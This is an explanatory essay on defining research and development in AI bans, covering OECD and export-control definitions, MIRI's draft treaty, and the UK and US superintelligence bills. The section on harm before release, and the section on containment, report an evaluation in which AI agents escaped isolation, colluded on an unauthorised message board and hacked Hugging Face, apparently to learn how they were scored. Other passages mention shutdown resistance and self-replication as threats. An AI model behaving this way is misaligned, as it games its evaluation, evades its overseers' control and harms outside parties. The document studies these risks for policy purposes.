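# Defining research and development in AI law: whether testing, design and analysis should be prohibited

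## What research and development means in law and in AI work

Research and development (R&D) is the work of gaining new knowledge and turning it into new products and processes. Governments have defined the term for decades, mostly to measure what their countries spend on it or to keep sensitive parts of it from foreign rivals. Since 2023, campaigners and legislators have been drafting treaties and bills to ban the most dangerous kinds of artificial intelligence, especially artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans. Their drafters have to decide which acts to forbid. A ban might cover only building a system, or it might also cover the work before and after, such as designing products, testing prototypes and analysing results.

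Some early proposals left "research and development" undefined. *Student competition for drafting a treaty* (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023) offered prizes for a treaty that would prohibit training models with more than 500 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), impose a general moratorium on large-scale "research and development", and commit states to criminalise the "development" of superintelligence. The brief left students to define all of these terms.

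Suppose a team at an AI company tests an unreleased model, studies the results and then changes the model's design. Most people would call the design change "development" but hesitate over the testing and analysis. Lawyers can draw on two existing definitions, one from economic statistics and one from export control, but the two differ on which of these acts count.

### The statistical definition

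The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, sets the standard definition for statistics. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of it. The manual divides this work into three categories:

- **Basic research** seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view. The OECD's computing example is the study of how general algorithms behave when they process a lot of data in real time.
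- **Applied research** also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Devising a new programming language belongs here.
- **Experimental development** draws on existing knowledge, and adds to it, in order to make new products or processes or improve old ones. Writing new applications software is an example.

An activity counts as R&D only if it meets all five criteria. It must be novel, aiming at new findings, and creative, resting on ideas that are not obvious. It must be uncertain, because nobody can determine its outcome, cost or duration in advance. It must be systematic, which means planned, budgeted and recorded. Its results must be transferable or reproducible, so that other people could use them.

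These criteria exclude copying or reverse-engineering a competitor's product, because the knowledge is not new. They also exclude routine tests, even when R&D staff carry them out, and data collection that is not an integral part of an R&D project.

The OECD normally counts designing, building and testing a prototype as R&D, so long as the main objective is to make further improvements. R&D ends once the team has made any necessary modifications and completed the tests satisfactorily. Building more copies after that is not R&D, even if the same people do it. If a fault later turns up in production and fixing it takes new research, the OECD counts the fix as "feedback" R&D. It concedes that the cut-off between experimental development and routine pre-production work is hard to define, and leaves it to "engineering judgement".

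Whether the team with the unreleased model was doing R&D depends on why it ran the tests. If the team wanted to improve the model, the testing, analysis and redesign can all be R&D, but a standard check run to satisfy a regulator is routine compliance rather than R&D.

A safety evaluation before release is harder to classify as R&D or not, because it seems fair to compare it to either of two activities that the OECD treats differently. The OECD excludes pre-production units that a company uses to obtain technical or legal certification, which suggests that a safety evaluation is not R&D. But by convention it includes the first three phases of clinical trials, in which doctors test whether a new drug is safe and effective before the authorities approve it.

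### The export control definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Its regulations, at 15 CFR 772.1, relate "development" to "all stages prior to serial production". Their examples include design research, design analyses, design concepts, the assembly and testing of prototypes, pilot production schemes and layouts. The definition does not require novelty or uncertainty, and the purpose of a test makes no difference. On a natural reading, the team's testing, analysis and redesign are all development.

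Other American rules use much the same words, so a legislator who wants a broad definition has plenty of precedent. The arms export regulations, under the heading *Development, production, and related terms; Basic and applied research*, add that development includes modifying an existing design. Under these regulations, a product already in production stays in production when its reliability, quality or cost is improved, but a new version that changes its "basic performance or capability" is in development until it enters production itself. A Treasury rule on American investment in sensitive technology abroad, *Develop* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations, uses the list to define "develop" as engaging in any of the stages before serial production. The Commerce Department's rule for reclaiming chip subsidies, in its definition of *Research and development*, includes the experimental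 production and testing of models and devices.

### What changes when the definition creates a crime

The OECD wrote its definition of research and development for measurement, and its manual warns users of this. A statistician who misclassifies a round of tests makes a national total slightly wrong, but the error doesn't send anyone to prison.

BIS uses its definition of development to classify technology. Its control list covers items such as technology for the development of codebreaking equipment. An exporter checks the item against the list and the destination against a chart of countries to see whether the shipment needs a licence. An engineer doesn't break the export rules by testing a prototype codebreaker at her own bench. She could break them by sending the know-how abroad without a required licence, though the rules exempt fundamental research intended for publication. The definition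 can be broad because many other conditions must hold before anyone is in breach.

A statute that forbids people to develop superintelligence has fewer of these conditions. Development itself becomes the offence, and if the legislature borrows the export wording, drawing up a "design concept" for a forbidden system is as much a crime as building one. The words "such as" also make the export list open-ended, so a scientist could not be sure that an activity was lawful merely because the list omitted it.

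Borrowing the OECD's definition would make a ban too narrow. A company that trained an exact copy of a rival's forbidden model could argue that its work was not novel and therefore not R&D. A team that kept no records could argue that its work was not systematic. Excluding such work makes sense in a survey of innovation but would be absurd in a ban.

The OECD's reliance on purpose would also be awkward in a ban. Companies describe their own projects in surveys, and where a government offers tax relief for R&D, they have a reason to classify too much of their work as R&D. Under a ban, everyone would have a reason to call their work routine testing instead. A prosecutor would then have to prove what the team was really trying to do, as part of the mental element of the offence (the state of mind that the law requires).

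The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, published a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of its leaders. Under *Article II*, AI development that breaks the treaty's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Between governments, that presumption avoids a lot of argument about motives. In a criminal trial, it would relieve the prosecutor of proving the developer's aim, the hardest part of the case, and a defendant would certainly challenge it.

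### How developers make an AI model

Work on a new model begins with an idea, perhaps a different way to arrange the network or filter its training text. Researchers try the idea on small models, which cost little to train, and discard most of them after testing. If a small model with the change does better than one without it, the idea may be worth trying at full scale. Researchers therefore test models and analyze results well before they train the full-scale model.

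The next stage is pretraining, a large computing run that gives the model its general abilities. The computer feeds the model huge amounts of data and adjusts its parameters until the model predicts the data well. In post-training, developers adjust the parameters further to make the model useful and well behaved. They may show it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt and the computer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

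Evaluation means running the trained model on tests without changing it. Some tests measure abilities, such as programming, and others check for dangers, such as whether the model will help someone make a weapon. Staff often use the model in their own work before its public release, and the company keeps updating it afterward.

In practice, these stages overlap and repeat. Engineers evaluate saved copies of a model halfway through pretraining, and may change the data or restart the run if the scores are poor. If the model does badly at programming, the team goes back to post-training with more programming tasks. Complaints from staff and customers shape the next update.

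Reinforcement learning includes testing, because training involves grading the model's attempts. Engineers can use the same tasks and grader for an evaluation if they switch off the step that updates the model's parameters. A law that bans training and permits testing therefore has to distinguish them by whether the parameters are updated.

MIRI's draft defines a "training run" as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search and learning methods. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, along with large-scale searches over training settings if they update parameters. The draft separately defines the methods used to create frontier models, and excludes prompting (the written instructions a user gives a model) from them because prompting does not change the parameters.

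Engineers can tell fairly easily whether work updates a model's parameters, but that test does not separate harmless work from work that makes models more powerful. An evaluator who finds exactly where a model is weak shows the training team what to fix without changing any parameters. MIRI's draft restricts training runs, and its *Article VIII* also restricts research into better methods for creating frontier models.

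None of these texts sorts the stages of AI work one by one. Applied to them, the definitions would give roughly this result:

| Stage | OECD: R&D? | BIS: "development"? | MIRI: "training run"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Yes, if it meets the five criteria | Yes | No |
| Small experiments | Yes, if they meet the five criteria | Yes | Yes, when they update parameters |
| Pretraining | Yes, unless it copies a known model | Yes | Yes |
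| Post-training | Yes, unless routine | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Depends on its purpose | Yes, before serial production | No |
| Internal use | Mostly no | Unclear | No |
| Release | No | Probably not | No |
| Updates | Only if they need new research | Unclear | Yes, when they change parameters |

The export wording leaves unclear whether a model used only internally is still in development, because AI has no obvious equivalent of serial production. Once a model exists, copying it costs almost nothing, so there is no start of manufacturing to mark the end of development. If release marks the end, a model that a company's staff use for a year without selling it is "in development" throughout. If the first finished copy marks the end, much of the evaluation happens too late to count as development. For updates, the arms export test is more helpful than the BIS wording. Under that test, a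 patch that makes a model more reliable would leave it in production, while one that gave it a new capability would put it back into development.

### Bans, licences, reporting duties and exemptions

How much a broad definition matters depends on the kind of rule that uses it. A ban forbids an activity outright. A licensing requirement forbids it until an authority gives permission, usually with conditions. A reporting duty allows it, provided that people tell the authority what they are doing. An exemption excludes some activities from a rule that would otherwise apply to them.

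Most proposals combine these. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause is a temporary ban that would probably be replaced by something like a licence.

Others draw the boundary with a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes two. States would prohibit developing and using systems above the higher one, the "Moratorium Threshold". Developers could proceed with systems between that and a lower "Danger Threshold" if they showed that they were following safeguards such as outside audits. *International Agreements on AI Safety*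 (2025) proposes a threshold above which development needs rigorous oversight, with a network of national AI safety institutes that could order a pause. MIRI's draft divides listed research topics into a "controlled" class, which governments would monitor, and a "banned" class.

Licences and reporting duties work well together. Under one American arrangement for encryption products, the Bureau of Industry and Security lets a company export unlimited quantities to specified destinations, and the company generally has to report its sales every six months. If the definition is too broad, a reporting duty may make a team spend an afternoon describing an evaluation that doesn't interest regulators, while a ban could make the evaluation a crime.

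Exemptions can make a broad ban workable. One precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which, according to *Article III* of MIRI's draft, has 193 parties and combines a prohibition with "some narrow exemptions." A legislator who wants to protect safety testing could write an exemption for it or define development so as to exclude it. The choice can matter in court because the prosecution has to prove that the accused's conduct meets the definition, but in many legal systems the accused has to produce at least some evidence that an exemption applies.

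### From treaty to domestic law

A treaty binds the states that join it. Under *Article I* of MIRI's draft, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, or seek to, and to "prohibit and prevent all such development within their borders and jurisdictions". Only the second promise would reach a private company, and a government can keep it only by changing its own law. After ratifying, it would normally ask its legislature for a statute that creates the offence, sets the penalty and gives some agency the power to investigate. In Britain a treaty creates no offence until Parliament legislates. In the United States some treaties take direct effect in the courts, but prosecutors still need an act of Congress to charge anyone with a crime.

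Monitoring also needs domestic law. A later version of MIRI's agreement, described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), would require states to track large clusters of AI chips and to take domestic measures that let other parties verify the restrictions on research. MIRI relies mainly on controlling chips because software is harder to monitor.

The treaty's wording may need to change when states write it into statute. Article I also forbids states to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". That phrase can work for diplomats, who can meet and argue about a doubtful case, but an engineer bound by the same words in a criminal code has to decide alone, before she runs an experiment, whether it is forbidden. A careful legislature would replace the phrase with something more exact, but each would choose its own wording, so the same treaty could end up forbidding different acts in different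 countries.

National proposals define superintelligence differently. The campaign group ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* defines it as a system that can seriously damage British security by neutralising or circumventing the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Sanders and Casar's bill includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. If both bills became law, the team with the unreleased model might be working on a system that is prohibited in the United States but lawful in the United Kingdom.

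## The case for banning testing, design and analysis along with building

The British and American bills define superintelligence differently, but both would punish people for work on unreleased systems, including some that fall well short of superintelligence. The first argument for such a broad ban is that an AI system can do harm while its developers are still testing it. Developers also use testing to make systems more capable, and if the law banned only "building", companies could continue the same work under another name.

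### Harm before release

Much of product safety law concentrates on the point of sale, because a car with bad brakes endangers few people until the manufacturer sells it. An AI system that can act on its own could endanger people before release, because its developers run it many times to test it and to help with their own work, often on computers with some connection to others. If the system can break into networks or deceive the staff, it can do so during a test.

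Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, made this point to the House of Commons. He described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. A guest commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, similarly urges the government to treat the development of superintelligence as an unprecedented security threat.

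AI companies have made promises that rest on the same reasoning. Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling its models, delay deploying them, or both if the technology outpaced its safeguards. If the companies had expected danger only from release, they would have had no reason to promise more than a delayed launch. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites these promises in support of the American bill and accuses the companies of doing little to keep them.

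In July 2026 a test caused harm outside the company that ran it. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents (systems that take actions, such as running programs, as well as writing text) when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the agents sent each other tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

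The same office reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their systems escaped human control and hacked into other companies. The July break-in is good evidence that running a test can harm outsiders. It is much weaker evidence of how a superintelligent system would behave, and it does not show whether such tests should be forbidden or run more carefully.

### How testing makes a system more capable

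The argument for including design and analysis in a ban is that they produce much of the knowledge that makes the next system stronger. Harm during testing might justify a ban on running dangerous systems, but it would not justify criminalizing a design document or a spreadsheet of test scores, which cannot cause such harm themselves.

Suppose a company's researchers test thirty changes to the training method on small models and learn from the scores that only one keeps helping as the models get larger. The company then includes that change in a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The large run uses nearly all the computing power, but the researchers made the discovery earlier, in the tests on small models.

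If the law banned only the final training run, a company could lawfully do all the other work and keep the method it developed. It could then publish the method, sell it or give it to a subsidiary in a country with no ban. Further research might also make the final run cheaper and quicker, which would give regulators less time to detect it. A legislature that wants to prevent superintelligence permanently therefore has a reason to slow the earlier research as well as the final run.

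The argument gets stronger when AI systems do the research themselves. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI that designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. "Building" is hard to separate from the other stages of that process. The system proposes a change, trains a version, tests it and uses the scores to choose the next change, and it could repeat this many times without anyone's approval.

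AI already appears to be speeding up its own development. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, as Del Schlangen reported that month in the magazine Reason. This is still far from a system that improves itself unaided, but supporters of a ban would rather pass it before such a system exists.

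But testing is also how people find out that a model is dangerous, so a ban on all testing would leave companies and governments knowing less about the systems they already have. One compromise is to forbid only tests that people run to improve a dangerous ability. ControlAI attempts roughly this in the British bill, but the crime then depends on the tester's intent.

### The same work under another name

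If the law banned only building a superintelligence, developers could describe the same work as something else. A company can call a large training run an experiment in scaling, a finished model a research prototype, and months of reinforcement learning an evaluation programme, since training and evaluation may use the same tasks and grader. It can also divide the work so that one firm designs the model, a contractor writes the training tasks and a partner abroad does the training, in which case the firm and the contractor could truthfully say that they had built nothing.

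How much relabelling matters depends on how the law describes building. A statute that uses the bare word "develop" leaves a lot of room for it. A rule about a physical fact, such as whether a large computation changes a model's parameters, leaves much less, because the fact stays the same whatever the company calls the project. So relabelling is a good argument against a narrow ban that is vaguely worded, but a weaker one if the wording is precise.

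If a broad ban forbids research into more capable AI but exempts safety research, companies will call their work safety research. Some will be right, because plenty of work serves both purposes. The drafters therefore have to decide whether a good purpose excuses a dangerous project. In the British bill, ControlAI decided that it does not.

### The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI wrote the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group published it on 7 September 2026, as MLex reported in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel introduced it the next day as a Ten Minute Rule bill, a procedure that gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for legislation they propose.

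An earlier draft of the bill, from May, has the same central aim as the introduced version, to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. Its definition of superintelligence differs by one word from the one Out-Law quoted from the introduced bill, "capabilities" instead of "capability", which doesn't change the meaning.

The May draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would restrict both superintelligence and its precursors, meaning things that could lead to it. The government would monitor "precursor resources", especially computing power. The bill would also require developers to take precautions against improving "precursor skills", which are abilities of an AI system, and ban work on "precursor accelerants", which are research aims.

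#### Precursor skills and accelerants

Under clause 5, a precursor skill is an ability whose improvement reasonably suggests that superintelligence is getting closer. The home secretary would have to list four of them in regulations and could add more:

- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems and networks
- manipulating or deceiving people into doing things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm
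- obtaining enough money, credit or income to acquire staff, services or infrastructure
- designing, making or procuring dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons or robots that can injure people

A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently". It does so when people are involved only nominally, merely supply resources or carry out the system's directions, or otherwise lack meaningful control over the steps that matter. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably qualify, but a program that helps a human hacker write code would not if the hacker still directs the attack.

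Clause 6 defines an accelerant as a scientific or technological objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The home secretary would have to list automated AI research and development as one. This means enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". The clause's long list of examples includes choosing research hypotheses, producing training data, designing reward mechanisms, running whole research projects and designing specialised AI chips. Another example is to "design, implement, train, test, optimise or validate AI systems or their components".

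Read quickly, that item looks like a ban on testing AI. In fact the verbs describe what the AI system would do. An engineer who tests a model herself is not working on an accelerant, but she may be if she creates a system that designs and runs the tests without her. The definition of material autonomy has two parts. The AI must determine or materially influence the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person must have specified or approved them before each material stage. (The drafting needs another pass, since the subsection that defines material autonomy refers to itself by mistake.)

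#### Intent, recklessness and the research excuse

A person could break clause 7 by intentionally engaging in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" a superintelligent system, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Activities designed to facilitate development include any that aim to materially improve a precursor skill and any that fit the description of an accelerant.

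The words "designed to facilitate" bring human testing and analysis within the bill's scope. If a researcher runs hacking tests so that the training team can improve the model's hacking ability, then on a natural reading she is engaged in an activity designed to improve a precursor skill, even though she never changes the model's parameters. A colleague who runs the same tests to decide whether the model is safe to keep has a different purpose and so a much better defence.

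Recklessness under clause 8 requires a substantial risk that the work could develop a superintelligence or help someone else to develop one. The person must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. The court presumes that the risk was substantial if the work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. Without evidence to the contrary, a developer is also reckless if they fail to take the precautions that the government prescribes and the failure is materially connected with that risk.

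Judges would have to consider any failure to act on warnings or "test results", so ControlAI expects developers to test their models. A company that saw its model becoming a much better hacker and kept training it would be in a weak position. A company that avoided testing so as not to find out would hardly be better off, because it would have failed to consider the risk. The bill restricts testing for some purposes, but it also relies on testing as evidence of what a developer knew.

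Clause 7(3) rules out three excuses for the intentional offence. Defendants could not rely on an intention to produce benefits "of any kind", on voluntary safety codes, or on the fact that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". A company that built an autonomous AI researcher to speed up the search for cancer drugs could not use that purpose as an excuse. The clause is ControlAI's answer to relabelling. It is severe because most AI research has some other purpose, and some of those purposes are excellent.

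Clause 14 comes closer than any other provision in the bill to banning a field of research. It creates a separate offence of intentionally engaging in activities within the description of an accelerant. The prosecution would have to show only that the defendant was deliberately working to automate AI research in the way clause 6 describes, not that the defendant wanted a superintelligence or was reckless about creating one.

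#### Penalties and prospects

The maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment, both for developing superintelligence under clause 7 and for working on an accelerant under clause 14. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court may add a daily fine if the offence continues. On conviction the court must order the defendant to forfeit anything relevant to the offence that was used or produced in the work, including model weights (the trained parameters), evaluation datasets and research records. The court must then order that this material be destroyed unless investigators or the courts need it as evidence.

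Judges would have to consider a defendant's seniority and any steps taken to reduce the risk, so a junior tester would presumably get a much shorter sentence than the executive who approved the project. Breaking only the rules on precautions leads to no more than a fine. Individuals also have a defence if they can show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Proving all three is a lot to ask of someone hired to run tests on part of a larger system.

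The government has refused to back the bill. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September asking him to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill is not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers are "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

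Parliament set the second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support, and MPs often introduce them to draw attention to an issue. ControlAI is also working with legislators in other countries, so the draft may matter more as a model for their laws than as a British statute.

### The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

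Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced their bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between those dates. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September included systems that merely match human performance. The bill as introduced covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and also one capable of planning and executing the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to an Associated Press report based on an advance copy, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti,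 2026). The sponsors were inconsistent even on 3 September, when they used the phrase "surpass human intelligence" in their press release.

Whether a ban covers AI that matches people or only AI that exceeds them could decide whether a product already on sale is illegal. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. If Brockman was right, Astra might have been a banned superintelligence under the summary's definition. Under the narrower definition, a prosecutor would have to prove that Astra was better than people, and the two sides would argue at length about which people and which tasks to use for the comparison.

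#### Prohibited acts and precursor characteristics

The change in definition matters less than it might, because the bill bans more than superintelligence. Schlangen explains in Reason that it also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The sponsors define this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and they list six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they also named subverting shutdown commands among the dangerous abilities they wanted to ban.

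The ban on possession covers prototype testing, even though "test" is not one of the four verbs, because a company cannot test a system that it may not possess. This requires no definition of research and development, and a company could hardly avoid the ban by renaming the project, since the model would still be on its computers. The ban on deployment also applies to internal use. Clause 9 of the British draft similarly makes it an offence to operate a superintelligent system, which covers testing because nobody can test a system without operating it.

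A researcher with an idea for a forbidden system, or a table of results from a lawful one, does not possess a forbidden system. Whether her design work or analysis broke the law would therefore depend on how broadly a court interpreted the word "develop".

The sponsors said in September that today's models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the systems that leading companies are developing now, which he considers a serious fault. A supporter of the ban could accept his reading and conclude instead that companies have already gone too far. The wording "could lead to" is harder to defend, since it might describe many harmless abilities.

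#### The pause, charters and penalties

The bill's separate pause on advanced AI development would apply from a threshold of 10^25 computing operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above the same threshold pose systemic risks. Once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set its rules, companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The department would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", as Sanders and Casar put it, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

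The pause and the ban would therefore cover different systems. A very large model with none of the forbidden traits would fall under the pause, and its developer could expect to resume work under the new rules. A smaller model that was good at hacking would fall under the ban, which has no end date.

An individual who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill provides for federally chartered AI companies, and a company that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means revoking a company's charter so that it ceases to exist. The penalties also cover attempts to violate or circumvent the ban, and reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

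Some of the people whose work the bill would restrict have endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the present course will most likely end in an "existential catastrophe". Cappelletti quotes both. These endorsements show that the idea has some support inside the laboratories, but not how widespread that support is.

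Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses in the November midterm elections and will take over in January 2027 (WilmerHale, a law firm, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs again. The bill would then need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight of AI.

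#### Casar's narrower proposal

Casar may try a smaller bill first. In early November, a day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and that some Republicans might support it. Reason reported that when asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the bill he and Sanders had already introduced. That bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

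If Casar borrowed the first of the six precursor characteristics as his definition, the bill would be fairly broad. A programming assistant that lets researchers work three times as fast could be said to "greatly accelerate" AI research, even if a person checks every line it writes. The British draft is narrower, because clause 6 applies only when the AI shapes the research and no person has specified or approved its plans at each material stage. A bill with that condition would let people design, test and analyse models with AI help, but forbid them to hand over the whole process.

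A ban on recursive self-improvement would address the most urgent worry about testing, that each round of tests leads straight to a stronger system. But it would not stop human researchers from reaching the same result more slowly.

### Whether containment rules would be enough

People who accept that a test caused harm in July can still oppose a ban on research. In their view, the problem was poor isolation. OpenAI ran agents with strong hacking skills on computers from which they could reach the outside world, and failed to notice their escape for nearly two weeks. A law could require companies to run such evaluations on machines with no outside connection, watch the agents' messages in real time and report any escape at once. Many governments already allow laboratories to study dangerous viruses under similar precautions, in sealed rooms with trained staff.

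California's lawsuit against OpenAI also focuses on safeguards. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate protections (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). Sobel himself has pursued a more limited remedy, an amendment on emergency shutdown powers that his supporters describe in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Measures like these keep the benefits of testing, such as learning from the July evaluation that hundreds of agents would join in an attack that nobody had asked for.

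Supporters of a ban can reply that a rule requiring OpenAI to isolate the agents would have required only what the company already intended and thought it was doing. Inspectors might have found the gap in the isolation, but they would have had to find it before the agents did.

The comparison with viruses also becomes weaker as AI systems improve, because a virus does not try to escape containment. Sobel warned the Commons that a superintelligent system would be capable of "improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". A system better than its keepers at finding software flaws would need only one that they had missed to escape. Shutdown powers work only if someone notices the escape while the system can still be stopped.

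This reply is persuasive about superintelligence but much less so about the agents that OpenAI tested in July, because better isolation and closer monitoring might well have prevented the break-in. The two bills' bans on superintelligence itself probably would not have applied to those agents, but their precursor provisions might have. Under the American bill, OpenAI could not lawfully have possessed agents with a forbidden ability to hack, so it could not lawfully have tested them. The British draft, if the work took place in Britain, would have made it an offence to improve the agents' hacking skill deliberately or recklessly, but an evaluation that only measured the skill would probably have been lawful.

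The choice between containment and a ban on testing therefore depends on how soon AI systems will be able to escape containment, and on whether anyone will recognise that point before reaching it. A legislature that chooses containment relies on its regulators to recognise that point in time, but an early ban on testing would give up years of useful knowledge about systems that could have been contained safely.

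Evidence about escapes does not bear directly on design and analysis, because a research paper cannot escape. The case for banning them rests on the claim that they bring developers closer to building a system that cannot be contained. Some lines of research clearly do this more than others, so a legislature that accepted the claim could ban the most dangerous ones by name and allow the rest.

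## The case for compute limits and a list of restricted research

A ban on specific lines of research would still allow most testing, design and analysis. Some of the people who most want to stop superintelligence prefer this to a ban on all "research and development". They would limit what inspectors can measure, chiefly the computing power used in a training run, and ban a short list of research topics that could make those limits useless. An engineer could then check her plans against the compute limit and the list instead of guessing how a court would interpret "develop".

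The lawyer Katalina Hernandez argues for this style of drafting in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*. Some proposals define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as whatever could lead to human extinction. Hernandez objects that such a rule takes effect only after the harm, when nobody would be left to enforce it. She wants clear thresholds instead, and points to nuclear treaties that ban specific precursors. Her objection goes a little too far, because a law can forbid a system that could cause extinction before the system causes any harm. But a prosecutor would still have to prove what an unreleased system could do, and nobody has a reliable way to test this.

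A clear boundary would also help people whose work is permitted. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, tsvibt (2024) suggests that researchers who want to work on other kinds of AI could then build careers in them, and might oppose regulation less. tsvibt also asks how a law could define "trying to write an AGI" at all.

### Miotti's compute cap

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture and later the head of ControlAI, wrote an early treaty of this kind, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It sets the Moratorium Threshold at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. The Danger Threshold is a thousand times lower, at 10^21. States would prohibit the development, deployment, use, possession and transfer of systems above the Moratorium Threshold, with no exemption for armed forces.

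The treaty contains no general ban on research. Miotti defined "algorithmic improvement" as better methods that make advanced AI cheaper to develop or more capable, but did not prohibit research into them. He expected dangerous systems to need less computing power over time, so the treaty would require states to meet at least once a year to review the thresholds.

He also relied on another clause, which commits states to prohibit the development and use of human-level AI and superintelligence, no matter how little computing power they need. A team could therefore stay well under the cap and still break the treaty. The clause makes sense as a backstop, but it brings back the vague word "development", which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

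### The training limits in MIRI's agreement

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a much more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under this agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers would have preferred to limit training according to what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they base the limits on computing power instead.

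| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any run above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Any run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

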